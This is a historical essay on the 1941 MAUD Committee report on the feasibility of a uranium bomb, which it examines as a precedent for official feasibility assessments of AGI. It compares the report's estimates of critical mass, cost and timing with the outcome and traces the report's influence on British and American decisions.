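# The 1941 MAUD Report as a precedent for official assessments of AGI

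## The uranium question before the committee met

In July 1941 a committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, reported that a uranium bomb was practicable and could be ready in time to affect the war. The report led Britain to start a bomb programme and helped start the Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the bombs of 1945. It comes up in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ) because it is an unusually clear feasibility finding, a reasoned conclusion that something not yet built can be built, with estimates of its effect, cost and date. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) treats the bomb as a reference case for technologies such as AI because the people working on it knew beforehand how much it might matter.

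When the committee first met, in April 1940, most physicists who had thought about a uranium bomb doubted that anyone could make one, though their reasons were quite different.

### Fission and the two kinds of uranium

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that a neutron had split the uranium nucleus in two, a process they called fission. Each fission yields about 200 million electronvolts, tens of millions of times the energy an atom releases when it burns. It also emits two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If two neutrons from every fission do so, the number of fissions doubles with each generation, and after eighty doublings it reaches about 10²⁴, roughly the number of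 atoms in a pound of uranium. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. Ord recounts that after the news of fission broke, three other physicists thought of it independently within about a week.

Ordinary uranium's mix of isotopes, forms of an element whose nuclei differ in weight, keeps it from exploding. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, argued in 1939 that the fission caused by slow neutrons occurs in uranium-235. Uranium-238 splits only when hit by a neutron with more than about a million electronvolts of energy. Fission releases fast neutrons, but collisions soon slow them to energies at which uranium-238 absorbs them without splitting, and the chain reaction dies out.

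One remedy is to slow the neutrons much further by placing the uranium in a light material such as graphite or heavy water. Very slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that a chain reaction can run even in natural uranium, as it did in the first reactors. The other remedy is to remove the uranium-238. Separating the isotopes is very difficult because they are chemically identical and differ in weight by little more than one per cent. Separation eventually took more than half of the Manhattan Project's budget.

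Size matters too, even for pure uranium-235. Neutrons appear throughout the volume of a lump but escape through its surface, so a bigger lump loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which the chain reaction sustains itself. It depends heavily on the cross-section, a measure of how likely a neutron is to react with a nucleus. Physicists express the cross-section as an area, as if the nucleus were a target, and measure it in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The larger the cross-section, the less distance a neutron travels before it reacts, and the smaller the critical mass.

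### What the sceptics were estimating

Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". That was sensible given what he knew. Nobody had yet discovered fission, and experimenters broke up nuclei by firing particles at them. Nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

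By the spring of 1939 that argument for scepticism no longer held, but scepticism persisted. Some British scientists worried that Germany might get hold of the uranium ore of the Belgian Congo, and a senior defence official asked Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air defence, what he thought. Tizard put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1, a bare number that nobody could check. The government still thought the danger worth some research, and Tizard's committee took it on.

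In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published an estimate that could be checked. He put the critical mass at 40 tonnes, or 12 tonnes inside a reflector, a surrounding layer that sends escaping neutrons back. Histories often give these figures as 44 and 13 American tons. Physics Today quotes the sentence in which Perrin used the French for "critical mass", the term physicists now use. Ord mistakenly presents Perrin's figures as estimates for uranium-235. Cameron Reed makes clear in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality* that they were for uranium oxide with the natural mix of isotopes. Ord's mistake makes the later drop from tonnes to grams look like a correction of one quantity by a factor of nearly 70,000, when the later estimate was for a different material. Perrin was too hopeful about the material he did consider, since by early 1940 physicists had concluded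 that even a large block of ordinary uranium would not sustain the reaction by itself.

Bohr accepted that uranium-235 was the isotope that mattered, but said in 1939 that a bomb could never be built "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". He was right that the obstacle was industrial, but he badly overestimated its size. By Ord's figures, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP and 0.2% of the workforce at its peak.

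George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London who later chaired the MAUD Committee, had spent months trying to get a chain reaction in natural uranium. By February 1940 he had failed, and he decided that the work was not worth pursuing.

These men were mostly answering different questions, not giving different odds on the same one. Rutherford was talking about bombardment without a chain reaction, Perrin about natural uranium oxide, and Thomson about natural uranium in a laboratory. Bohr came closest to describing the bomb that was eventually built, but he had no figure for its critical mass, and without one nobody could say how large the factory had to be.

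In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born theorist at the University of Birmingham, had already submitted a paper with a formula for the critical size in a fast-neutron chain reaction. Reed, in *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, calls it the first detailed analysis of the physics involved. Peierls put no numbers into the published version. He later recalled that the formula gave uranium a critical mass on the order of tons, so he saw no connection with a weapon.

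### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Frisch had come to Birmingham in the summer of 1939, and the war kept him there. He and Peierls were refugees, and the authorities would not let enemy aliens work on radar. They could work on nuclear physics, which seemed less sensitive. According to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025), Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen if one had a large sample of pure uranium-235. They wrote up the answer in two parts, a few pages in plain language for officials and a technical appendix.

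Frisch and Peierls (1940) first ruled out slow neutrons in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. A slowed neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit a nucleus. In that time the heated uranium would burst its container and expand until the neutrons escaped, and the energy released would be of the same order as from ordinary explosives. A bomb therefore needs fast neutrons, which are useless in natural uranium for the reasons above. Pure uranium-235 contains no uranium-238 to absorb neutrons, so they don't need to be slowed. The reaction then grows by a factor of about 2.7 every four billionths of a second, and a good part of the energy is released before the metal flies apart.

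Nobody had measured how uranium-235 behaves under fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls estimated its critical mass from theory. They reasoned that almost every collision would cause fission, and they assumed a cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns), 2.3 neutrons per fission and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre. At that density, a cubic centimetre holds about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei. The average distance a neutron travels before a collision is 1 divided by the product of that number and the cross-section, which gives 2.6 cm. Peierls's formula put the critical radius at 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of that radius is the size of a golf ball and weighs about 600 grams.

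The estimate of the critical mass depends heavily on the assumed fission cross-section of 10 barns. If the true value were 5 barns, a neutron would travel twice as far before hitting a nucleus, the critical radius would double to 4.2 cm, and the critical mass, which is proportional to the cube of the radius, would rise eightfold to nearly 5 kg. Frisch and Peierls gave the weight of a 4.2 cm sphere as 4.7 kg when they estimated how large an explosion to expect. By their figures, a sphere of that size would release about a tenth of its fission energy, and they estimated that a 5 kg bomb would be equivalent to several thousand tons of dynamite. With half the cross-section, the same 5 kg would have been barely critical and the explosion feeble.

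The true cross-section is lower still. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, sets the 1940 inputs beside modern ones:

| | Memorandum, 1940 | Modern value |
|---|---|---|
| Fission cross-section (barns) | 10 | 1.24 |
| Cross-section for fission and scattering together, as it affects escape (barns) | 10 | 5.0 |
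| Neutrons per fission | 2.3 | 2.57 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 15 | 18.9 |
| Critical mass, bare sphere (kg) | 0.6 | 46 |

The estimate of the critical mass was too small by a factor of nearly 80. Applying the cube rule to the first row alone gives over 300 kg, which is too high, because the rule holds only if the other inputs stay the same and every collision causes a fission. Most collisions merely deflect the neutron, which keeps it inside the metal for longer and gives it more chances to cause a fission. This lowers the critical mass, as do the higher density and neutron yield. According to a 1994 note in one reprint of Frisch and Peierls, the cross-section was about three times too high and the critical mass about 30 times too low. Both errors are larger on Chadwick's figures.

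The figure of 10 barns seems to have come from a Paris measurement of about 11 barns, but that was the total for all collisions in natural uranium, and fission was only a small part of it. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that the choice was not unreasonable at the time, though Frisch himself called the figure "vastly optimistic" in 1967. There was also published evidence against it. Merle Tuve, in Washington, had measured fission in natural uranium with neutrons too slow to split uranium-238, and scaling his result up for the rarity of uranium-235 gives about 0.4 barns, which is about three times too low. Bohr and John Wheeler had reported Tuve's natural-uranium result in a 1939 paper that, as Chadwick points out, Frisch and Peierls knew. A careful reader in early 1940 could therefore have defended anything from 0.4 to 10 barns. On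 the memorandum's own assumptions, the critical mass varies by a factor of more than 15,000 across that range. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and later a member of the committee, noticed the conflict and set about measuring the cross-section properly.

The small critical mass made the industrial side look manageable. Frisch and Peierls proposed separating the isotopes by thermal diffusion, in which a uranium gas sits between a hot and a cold surface and the lighter isotope drifts towards the hot one. They estimated that 100,000 tubes, each 150 cm long, would yield 100 grams a day of 90% pure uranium-235. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days, enough for a 5 kg bomb would take fifty days, and a bare critical mass at the modern value would take about fifteen months. It is hard to know whether officials would have been as receptive to that last figure. The method was a poor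 choice in any case, because the Americans found that thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium to weapons grade and used it only as a first stage.

The part for officials was mostly about Germany. Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone there had had the same idea, but all the theoretical data had been published, and a Munich professor, Klaus Clusius, had invented the best method of separating isotopes. No shelter would protect a large population against such a bomb, so the only effective reply was the threat of a similar one. Separation would take several months at best, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. They therefore wanted production to start at once, even if Britain never meant to use the weapon. They thought it might well not, because the fallout would probably kill many civilians. This argument holds however likely a German bomb was,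 as long as one was possible. The evidence suggests that the German programme never in fact considered a fast-neutron bomb.

Mark Oliphant, who headed Frisch and Peierls's department, passed their memorandum to Tizard, who sent it to Thomson. Thomson, whose group was about to disband, changed his mind. Frisch and Peierls had written that the "only uncertainty" was the critical size. That was too confident, since they admitted in the same pages that they could not reliably estimate the plant's cost. Still, this uncertainty was more useful than odds of 100,000 to 1 because it could be investigated. A laboratory could measure the cross-section of uranium-235 and the number of neutrons per fission, and engineers could find out how many grams a day a separating plant would produce. Frisch and Peierls wrote that a small separated sample would settle the critical size, and that experiments in the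 meantime could strongly support their estimate.

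## How the MAUD Committee reached its finding, and how accurate it was

Thomson's committee first met on 10 April 1940 in the Royal Society's rooms in London and spent the next fifteen months replacing Frisch and Peierls's assumptions with measurements and better calculations. Tizard was still doubtful and, according to Lee's *Crucial?* (2022), told the War Cabinet there was a very low probability of "anything of real military significance".

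### The committee and its laboratories

The first members were the physicists Thomson, James Chadwick, John Cockcroft, Mark Oliphant and Philip Moon. The physicists Patrick Blackett and Charles Ellis, the chemist Norman Haworth and an official from the Ministry of Aircraft Production joined later. The ministry took over the committee in mid-1940. The code name came from a telegram from Bohr that ended with a message for "Maud Ray Kent". Maud Ray was Bohr's housekeeper and came from Kent, but the recipients suspected that the words were an anagram about radium.

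Four universities did the research, mostly under committee members. Chadwick's group at Liverpool measured cross-sections and tested thermal diffusion as a way to separate isotopes. At Oxford, Franz Simon, a refugee from Germany, worked on another method. Peierls led the theoretical work at Birmingham, where Haworth's chemists studied uranium compounds. At Cambridge, two physicists from Paris, who had escaped to England with the French stock of heavy water, showed that a chain reaction could run in a mixture of heavy water and uranium oxide. When a member doubted a number, a colleague could often measure it. But members were also judging work they had an interest in continuing.

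The committee's work cost little. The universities paid for everything until September 1940, when the ministry signed contracts for £3,000 at Cambridge, £2,000 at Liverpool, £1,500 at Birmingham and £1,000 at Oxford. It later raised the Cambridge and Oxford sums, bringing the total for the contracts to £12,000, and spent another £5,000 on uranium hexafluoride, the gas that a separation plant would need. The combined £17,000 was about a third of one per cent of the committee's later estimate of the cost of a plant. Many of the senior scientists stayed on their university salaries.

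The MAUD Committee existed because of Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, but security rules kept both men off it. In September 1940 Thomson got round this by setting up a technical sub-committee that included them. In March 1941 the committee was reorganised into a small policy committee, which included Simon, and a larger technical committee for the people doing the work, which again included Frisch and Peierls. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, or his representative usually attended the technical meetings.

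Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), Britain's largest chemical company, agreed to make the uranium hexafluoride, looked into producing uranium metal, and later worked out a completion date with Metropolitan-Vickers, a heavy engineering firm. The physicists therefore had engineers to consult about the plant, though nobody at either company had built anything like it.

### What the laboratories found out

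The committee first needed to know the cross-section of uranium-235. Chadwick's group had no pure uranium-235, so it used natural uranium. The results were inconclusive, though they tended to support Frisch and Peierls. By March 1941 the American physicist Alfred Nier had separated a microscopic amount of uranium-235, and Merle Tuve's team in Washington was measuring it. The sample was too valuable to send to Britain, so Chadwick sent the Americans a list of the measurements he wanted. The cross-section was smaller than Frisch and Peierls had assumed, and the new estimate of the critical mass was about 8 kg, thirteen times their estimate of 600 grams.

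That figure was still nearly six times too low for a bare sphere. But the measurement ruled out a cross-section as small as Tuve's earlier result had implied. By the memorandum's formula, a cross-section that small would have meant a critical mass of more than nine tonnes and ended the project.

By the end of the summer of 1940, Peierls had come to prefer gaseous diffusion to thermal diffusion for separating the isotopes. Gaseous diffusion works because lighter molecules pass through a porous barrier slightly faster than heavier ones, at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of their mass. A molecule of uranium hexafluoride weighs 349 atomic mass units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238. The square root of 352/349 is about 1.0043, so one pass through a barrier improves the ratio of the isotopes by 0.43 per cent at best. Going from 0.7 to 99 per cent uranium-235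 takes more than 2,000 successive passes.

In December 1940 Simon turned this into a plant design. To produce 1 kg a day of 99 per cent uranium-235, he proposed 18,000 separating units with a total of 70,000 square metres of barrier. The plant would cover 40 acres, contain 70,000 tons of machinery and draw 60,000 kilowatts. He estimated that it would take 12 to 18 months and about £4 million to build, then 1,200 workers and £1.5 million a year to run. The design was specific enough for an engineer to check line by line, but little experimental evidence supported it. Simon's team had tested copper gauze as the barrier, using a mixture of carbon dioxide and water vapour instead of uranium hexafluoride, which was scarce, corrosive and hard to handle.

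Maurice Pryce, a theorist in the Liverpool group, calculated the bomb's efficiency, meaning the share of the uranium that would split before the bomb blew itself apart. He found that most of the reaction would be over in about a ten-millionth of a second and that 1 to 10 per cent of the uranium would split in that time. Even at 1 per cent, the bomb would release as much energy as 180,000 times its weight in TNT. By Ord's figures, the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium, four-fifths of it uranium-235, and released the energy of about 13,000 tons of TNT. That is an efficiency of about 1.4 per cent, which is within Pryce's range.

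However, the chemist George Kistiakowsky argued in a paper sent from the United States that a nuclear explosion would do very little damage, because most of its energy would heat the surrounding air. A few kilograms of uranium would not produce the large volume of hot, expanding gas that a chemical explosive does. If he was right, there would be no weapon, even if the committee was correct about everything else.

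Chadwick put the question to Geoffrey Taylor, a Cambridge physicist and the leading expert on explosions. In a letter to Chadwick on 10 May 1941, described in Brown's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, Taylor estimated that a 10 kg bomb releasing as much energy as 1,000 tons of TNT would produce a blast equal to only 300 to 500 tons. The rest of the energy would stay in the air as heat. He added that the shock wave would last longer than one from ordinary explosives and so do more damage to buildings. Taylor, Peierls and two colleagues then worked out the physics of the blast wave in more detail. Kistiakowsky was right that energy would be lost, but losing between half and three-quarters of it still left an enormous explosion. Taylor's conclusions became an appendix to the report.

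### The report of July 1941

Thomson wrote a first draft in June 1941, and the committee discussed it on 2 July. Chadwick did most of the editing, and the draft became two reports, one on a bomb and a shorter one on uranium as a source of power.

In its first report, the MAUD Committee (1941) said that its members had started "with more skepticism than belief" but had concluded that a bomb containing about 25 lb of uranium-235 would have the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT and leave the surrounding area dangerously radioactive for a long time. It estimated that a plant producing 1 kg a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million. After consulting Metropolitan-Vickers, ICI expected the material for the first bomb to be ready by the end of 1943, unless a "major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character" arose.

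The committee proposed a simple bomb in which ordinary explosives would fire together two pieces of uranium-235, each below the critical mass. The double gun holding them would weigh no more than a ton, and an aircraft would drop the bomb by parachute. To give officials an idea of the damage, the committee described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia. The ship had carried about 2,300 tons of explosives, and the blast destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile.

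The committee concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. It recommended that work continue with the highest priority and on an increasing scale, and that collaboration with the United States continue and expand, especially on experiments. The request was more cautious than this wording suggests. Planning for the factory had to start at once, but "no really large expenditure" would come until engineers had tested a 20-stage model, so a government could accept the report without committing itself to spending £5 million.

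Such a model could test the separation process but not the bomb itself. The MAUD Committee acknowledged that "the main principle cannot be tested on a small scale." Nothing explodes below the critical mass, so even the smallest possible test would require most of the cost of the plant. The members were nonetheless convinced of the principle, and thought it very unlikely that their figure for the critical size was wrong enough to change the conclusion. Ministers had to rely on a series of inferences that nobody could test as a whole. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the official history of the Los Alamos laboratory, there was still no absolute experimental confirmation in April 1943 that a bomb was feasible. For example, nobody had yet measured how many neutrons are released when a fast neutron causes a fission. Failure was extremely unlikely by then, but the Americans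 had committed themselves to the project before they could rule it out.

Blackett was the notable dissenter. He accepted that a bomb could be built but thought his colleagues were too optimistic about cost and time, and he did not believe Britain could have one by 1943. He recommended taking the project up with the Americans. He knew the same physics as the others but disagreed with them about industry, where the committee had the least evidence.

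### Forecast and outcome

Ord compares the committee's estimates with what happened, but several figures he attributes to the report differ from those in its first part. The table gives both sets of figures. Ord converts currency at four dollars to the pound.

| | Report, first part | Ord's figures for the report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material in one bomb | 25 lb (11 kg) | 10 kg | 64 kg, 80% uranium-235 |
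| Explosion (tons of TNT) | 1,800 | 3,600 | about 13,000 |
| Output of the plant | 3 bombs a month | 10 bombs a year | 1 bomb every two months |
| Cost of the plant | £5 million | $20 million | at least $870 million |
| Operating cost per bomb | none given | $1.4 million | $97 million |
| First bomb | material by end of 1943 | none given | August 1945 |

The small difference in mass is probably due to rounding. Taylor had also used a figure of 10 kg, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives 10 kg as the report's critical mass.

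The two figures for the explosion differ by a factor of exactly two, most likely because they measure different things. The committee described 1,800 tons as the bomb's "destructive effect", while Ord describes 3,600 tons as its energy, and Taylor estimated that at most about half the energy would go into the blast. But Pryce's lowest efficiency applied to 10 kg also gives an energy of 1,800 tons, so the committee's figure could be for energy too. If the first explanation is right, the 13,000 tons at Hiroshima should be compared with 3,600 tons, and the committee's estimate was too low by a factor of about four. Much of that gap comes from the larger amount of uranium in the real bomb, and the estimate per kilogram was good.

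The output figures are harder to reconcile. A plant that makes 1 kg a day makes 365 kg a year, enough for 32 bombs of 25 lb, which is in line with the committee's three a month. At ten bombs a year, each would contain more than 36 kg, and neither version of the report's figures includes a bomb that large. Ord's operating cost of $1.4 million per bomb seems to depend on the same number. The encyclopaedia article *Tube Alloys* puts the plant's annual costs at £1.5 million for running it and £2 million for materials, or $14 million altogether, and Ord's figure is a tenth of that. At three bombs a month, the cost would be about $0.4 million per bomb, and the committee's estimate would have been too low by a factor of about 250 instead of 70.

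It is fairer to compare operating costs per kilogram of uranium-235 than per bomb, because the Americans used almost five times as much in each bomb as the MAUD Report had assumed. Per kilogram, the report's estimate was too low by a factor of about 50. That probably overstates the error a little, because the American figure divides all operating costs to the end of 1945 by roughly three bombs' worth of material, and those costs include the months before the plants reached full output.

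The comparison of plant costs is sounder than the confusion over output might suggest, because one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months means about 0.8 kg of uranium-235 a day, close to the 1 kg a day that the committee had planned for. The Americans paid more than 40 times as much for roughly the same output, partly because they built several kinds of plant at once in a hurry. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the gaseous diffusion plant, which used the committee's preferred method, at $512 million by the end of 1945. Ord attributes 89 per cent of that to construction, which makes the construction cost about 23 times the committee's figure. During the war, the plant operated in series with the other plants.

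The National Academy of Sciences (1941) reviewed the question for the American government that November, with access to the British findings. It correctly expected a bomb in three to four years. Its estimate of $50 million to $100 million for a separation plant was closer than the MAUD Committee's, but still at least eight times too low.

The committee also misjudged plutonium as an alternative to uranium-235. Two of the Cambridge physicists, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather, had argued that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into this new element, which had not yet been named, and that it might explode as uranium-235 does. Chemists could extract it without separating isotopes. In its second report the committee recommended more research on plutonium but did not think reactors were worth pursuing during the war. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium from American reactors, and Ord estimates that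 the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. A more accurate forecast would have strengthened the committee's case for a bomb and changed its plan for making one.

Correcting the errors about the bomb itself would hardly have affected the decision, because a government that wanted the bomb described in the report would also have wanted the real one. Given the true critical mass, a bomb like the one used at Hiroshima would have taken seven weeks of the planned output instead of eleven days, but the explosion would have been several times larger than predicted.

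The MAUD Report underestimated cost and time. At the price the United States paid, the plant would have cost more than £200 million. Germany surrendered in May 1945, three months before the first bomb was ready for use, and Britain working alone would have taken longer. When British officials later considered building a bomb without American help, they found the cost staggering and thought the bomb unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war in Europe. Accurate figures in July 1941 would probably have ruled out a plant in Britain, as Blackett's advice implied, but not further research, which was cheap, or an approach to the United States, which could afford the plant. The worry about Germany would also have remained, because the MAUD Committee thought its own line of work likely to occur to "any capable physicist".

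## How the finding became a government programme

The MAUD Committee could only advise. It issued its reports at the end of July 1941, and a month later Churchill approved a bomb programme. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed war research for the American government, had a draft by mid-July. But the United States did not start an all-out effort until December and did not approve production plants until June 1942.

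### Churchill's approval and Tube Alloys

Lindemann wrote to Churchill on 27 August that the people working on the bomb put the odds at ten to one in favour of success within two years. His own estimate was between two to one against and even money. Two years earlier, Tizard had put the odds at 100,000 to 1 against. Lindemann still advised going ahead, because he thought it would be unforgivable to let Germany build the weapon first and use it to win the war or reverse a defeat. A one-in-three chance was enough to justify the project when the plant was expected to cost £5 million and the alternative might be losing the war.

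On 30 August Churchill passed this advice to the chiefs of staff. He told them he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement. He proposed putting the work under Sir John Anderson, a senior minister who had studied the chemistry of uranium as a young man. The chiefs of staff agreed on 3 September.

The War Cabinet's Scientific Advisory Committee, under Lord Hankey, reviewed the report only after that. It endorsed the project but expected it to take two to five years and wanted the full-size plant built in Canada. Its members had moved closer to Blackett, the MAUD Committee's dissenter, on both the timescale and the role of British industry. That autumn the government set up a directorate with the deliberately dull name Tube Alloys, with Wallace Akers of ICI as its director and Anderson as the responsible minister.

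### The American decisions of 1941 and 1942

The American effort had started earlier, in October 1939, when the economist Alexander Sachs brought Roosevelt a letter, drafted by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, that urged him to secure uranium and support research on fission. Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, a chronology by the American Institute of Physics, lists the committee's early budget as $6,000 at first, then $100,000 from the navy for isotope separation and $40,000 for work on chain reactions. According to Ord, the Americans did not consider a fast-neutron bomb made of uranium-235 until the British told them about it.

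In the spring of 1941 Bush received conflicting advice. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the cyclotron, wanted the work to go much faster. James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's close colleague, doubted that a bomb was in prospect and wanted to save money and scientists for projects such as radar. According to the historian Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee of experts, which the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton chaired. In May the committee reported that fission might power ships or produce radioactive poisons, and that there was a slim chance of a bomb. It recommended $350,000 and another six months of research. Bush and Conant were dismayed that the committee had said so little about engineering. They added engineers to it and on 11 July got essentially the same answer.

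A few days later, according to Atomic Archive, Bush and Conant received the draft MAUD Report from their liaison office in London. It contained the plan for a bomb that they had twice failed to get from the Academy.

Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in late August, officially to discuss radar. He also wanted to know why the British had heard almost nothing about the papers they had sent to Briggs. He called on Briggs in Washington and found that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man" had put them in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Oliphant then went to a committee meeting. Samuel Allison, a physicist who had just joined the committee, recalled that Oliphant "said 'bomb' in no uncertain terms". Oliphant told the members that they had no right to work on power plants, that the bomb would cost $25 million, and that Britain had neither the money nor the manpower,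 so building it was up to them.

From there he went to see Lawrence, who took the matter to Compton and Conant. By the end of September Conant had changed his mind. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got". On 3 October Thomson gave Conant the final MAUD Report.

Six days later Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, a meeting described in the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Bush summarised the British findings, discussed cost and time, and stressed that all of this was uncertain. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible and said that he could find the money. Bush could ask the army about construction, but he needed further permission to go beyond research and development. Roosevelt also restricted policy questions to a small group. Ord thinks this was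 a large mistake, because the scientists had thought harder than the politicians about what the bomb would mean. On 11 October Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly.

Bush had meanwhile gone back to the Academy a third time to ask a much narrower question, whether engineers could build a fission bomb. Compton's committee answered on 6 November that they could. It put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kg, a wide range that included the true value. Goldberg gives the estimated cost of the whole project as $133 million.

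Bush sent the findings to Roosevelt on 27 November but did not wait for an answer. On 6 December, the day before Pearl Harbor, Conant announced the all-out effort to the Uranium Committee, by then called the S-1 Section, along with the section's reorganisation. Lawrence, Compton and the chemist Harold Urey would each run part of the programme. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account, nobody had formally consulted the section beforehand, though most members strongly approved. Roosevelt's handwritten reply arrived on 19 January 1942. He wrote "OK" and advised Bush to keep the report in his own safe.

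In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that he had expedited the work "in every way possible" since the October meeting (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). Roosevelt answered that time now mattered as well as development. Hershberg's *James B. Conant* recounts that Roosevelt authorised Bush to hand the development work to the army if it could guarantee absolute secrecy. In June Roosevelt approved a full production programme. The first officer in charge made little progress, so Bush asked for someone more aggressive, and the army appointed Leslie Groves in September. A conference on 23 September put a Military Policy Committee over the project, with Groves "in executive charge", according to a later report by the committee, held by the National Security Archive. The project got the highest wartime priority for materials and labour. By the end of the year Groves had committed more than half a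 billion dollars, and he ordered full-size factories without waiting for pilot plants.

Ord marks the change by the American programme's spending, which was about $15 million in the three years before Groves's appointment and $1.8 billion in the three years after. These totals make the change look more sudden than it was. The grants in AIP's chronology up to the summer of 1941, plus the $350,000 that the Academy's committee recommended, add up to less than half a million dollars, so most of the $15 million was probably spent after Bush's reorganisation of December 1941. The MAUD Report helped to bring about that first, smaller increase. Roosevelt approved the factories more than ten months after the report came out, when he also had American research and the Academy's findings to go on.

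### How much Oliphant's visit mattered

Szilard said after the war that if Congress knew the true history of the project, it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one. Richard Rhodes quotes him in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), the best-known history of the subject. Ord relies heavily on Rhodes and also credits Oliphant. In Ord's account, Briggs filed the MAUD Report away, Oliphant found out, and he and Lawrence then won the argument in Washington. Ord says that Bush, as well as Briggs, held the programme back.

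Ord writes that Briggs kept the MAUD Report from American scientists for five months, but the draft was less than two months old when Oliphant arrived. Oliphant complained about "minutes and reports", so Briggs may have been keeping earlier papers in his safe since the spring. The bigger problem with this account is that Bush and Conant, who were above Briggs and mattered most, had already read the draft in July.

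Other historians put Bush at the centre. In the Department of Energy's account, he "moved swiftly" to take advantage of the MAUD Report. The account does not mention Oliphant, although the official history it draws on, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson (1962), covers Oliphant's visit. Goldberg leaves both Oliphant and the MAUD Report out of his account of the decision and describes the third Academy report as the "warrant" Bush used to reorganise the work. AIP recommends Rhodes as the most complete source on the early research but warns that he concentrates on some actors while neglecting others, and that he sometimes takes a "jaundiced view" of the pace of government support because he knows what came later.

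Goldberg's omission is hard to defend, since Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt four weeks before the Academy reported. But "swiftly" is also too strong. Bush met Roosevelt almost three months after the draft arrived, and Goldberg himself writes that Bush let the matter rest after July.

Oliphant's visit falls in that gap. He brought Bush no new information, but he told the American physicists what Briggs had not, and through Lawrence he reached Conant, who had been advising Bush to spend his money elsewhere. But Lawrence had already been campaigning since March, encouraged by Oliphant among others, and Bush had told him to work through the existing committees. Bush may also have been waiting for the official text of the report, which arrived six days before he saw Roosevelt. The visit and the report's arrival came within a few weeks of each other, so nobody can say how much each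 contributed. A reasonable guess is that the visit saved weeks or a few months.

A few months could have mattered a lot, because the Americans tested their first bomb only a month before Japan surrendered. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. He counts the scientists Britain sent to Los Alamos as well as the MAUD Report, but the report alone gives him a fairly strong case. Without it, Bush would have had the Academy's July 1941 advice to do six more months of research and then look again.

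Groves called British help "helpful but not vital", but he also wrote that without active British interest "there probably would have been no atomic bomb to drop on Hiroshima". Ord notes that these statements appear to contradict each other. They are compatible if Groves meant that the Americans could have done the technical work alone but would not have pursued it hard enough without British pressure.

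Conant was blunter in a letter of December 1942, reproduced in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012). He urged Bush to settle the terms of British participation and gave many reasons for going on without the British. By then the Americans had the factories under way and Britain had little left to bargain with. Churchill's government had been slow to take up Roosevelt's offer of a joint project, and the two countries did not merge their programmes until August 1943. Conant was judging what Britain could still contribute, so his view has little bearing on what the MAUD Report had done in 1941.

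### Feasibility as a secret

Ord argues that one of the most important secrets of the bomb was that it could be built. He compares a government deciding whether to try with a bidder in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid and only the winner gets anything. A government that spends too little to build a bomb loses the money. In 1941 nobody knew the price to within a factor of ten, or whether the work would take years or decades.

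A feasibility finding is valuable to a government that has to pay the full cost of a bomb before it learns whether the bomb works. If the bomb costs C, is worth V and has a probability p of working, trying makes sense only if p × V is greater than C. On Lindemann's lower odds p was one third, so a £5 million plant was worth building if the bomb was worth more than £15 million. At the price the Americans eventually paid, more than £200 million, the bomb had to be worth over £600 million. A government that learns that another country has succeeded can set p close to 1.

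The comparison with an auction is loose, because bidders compete, whereas the cost of a bomb depended on physics and engineering. Governments also did not have to pay it all at once. The MAUD Committee asked for a 20-stage model before any large expenditure, and Roosevelt approved the American work in steps. The results of each step informed the decision about the next, until Groves skipped the pilot plants and took the gamble that Ord describes.

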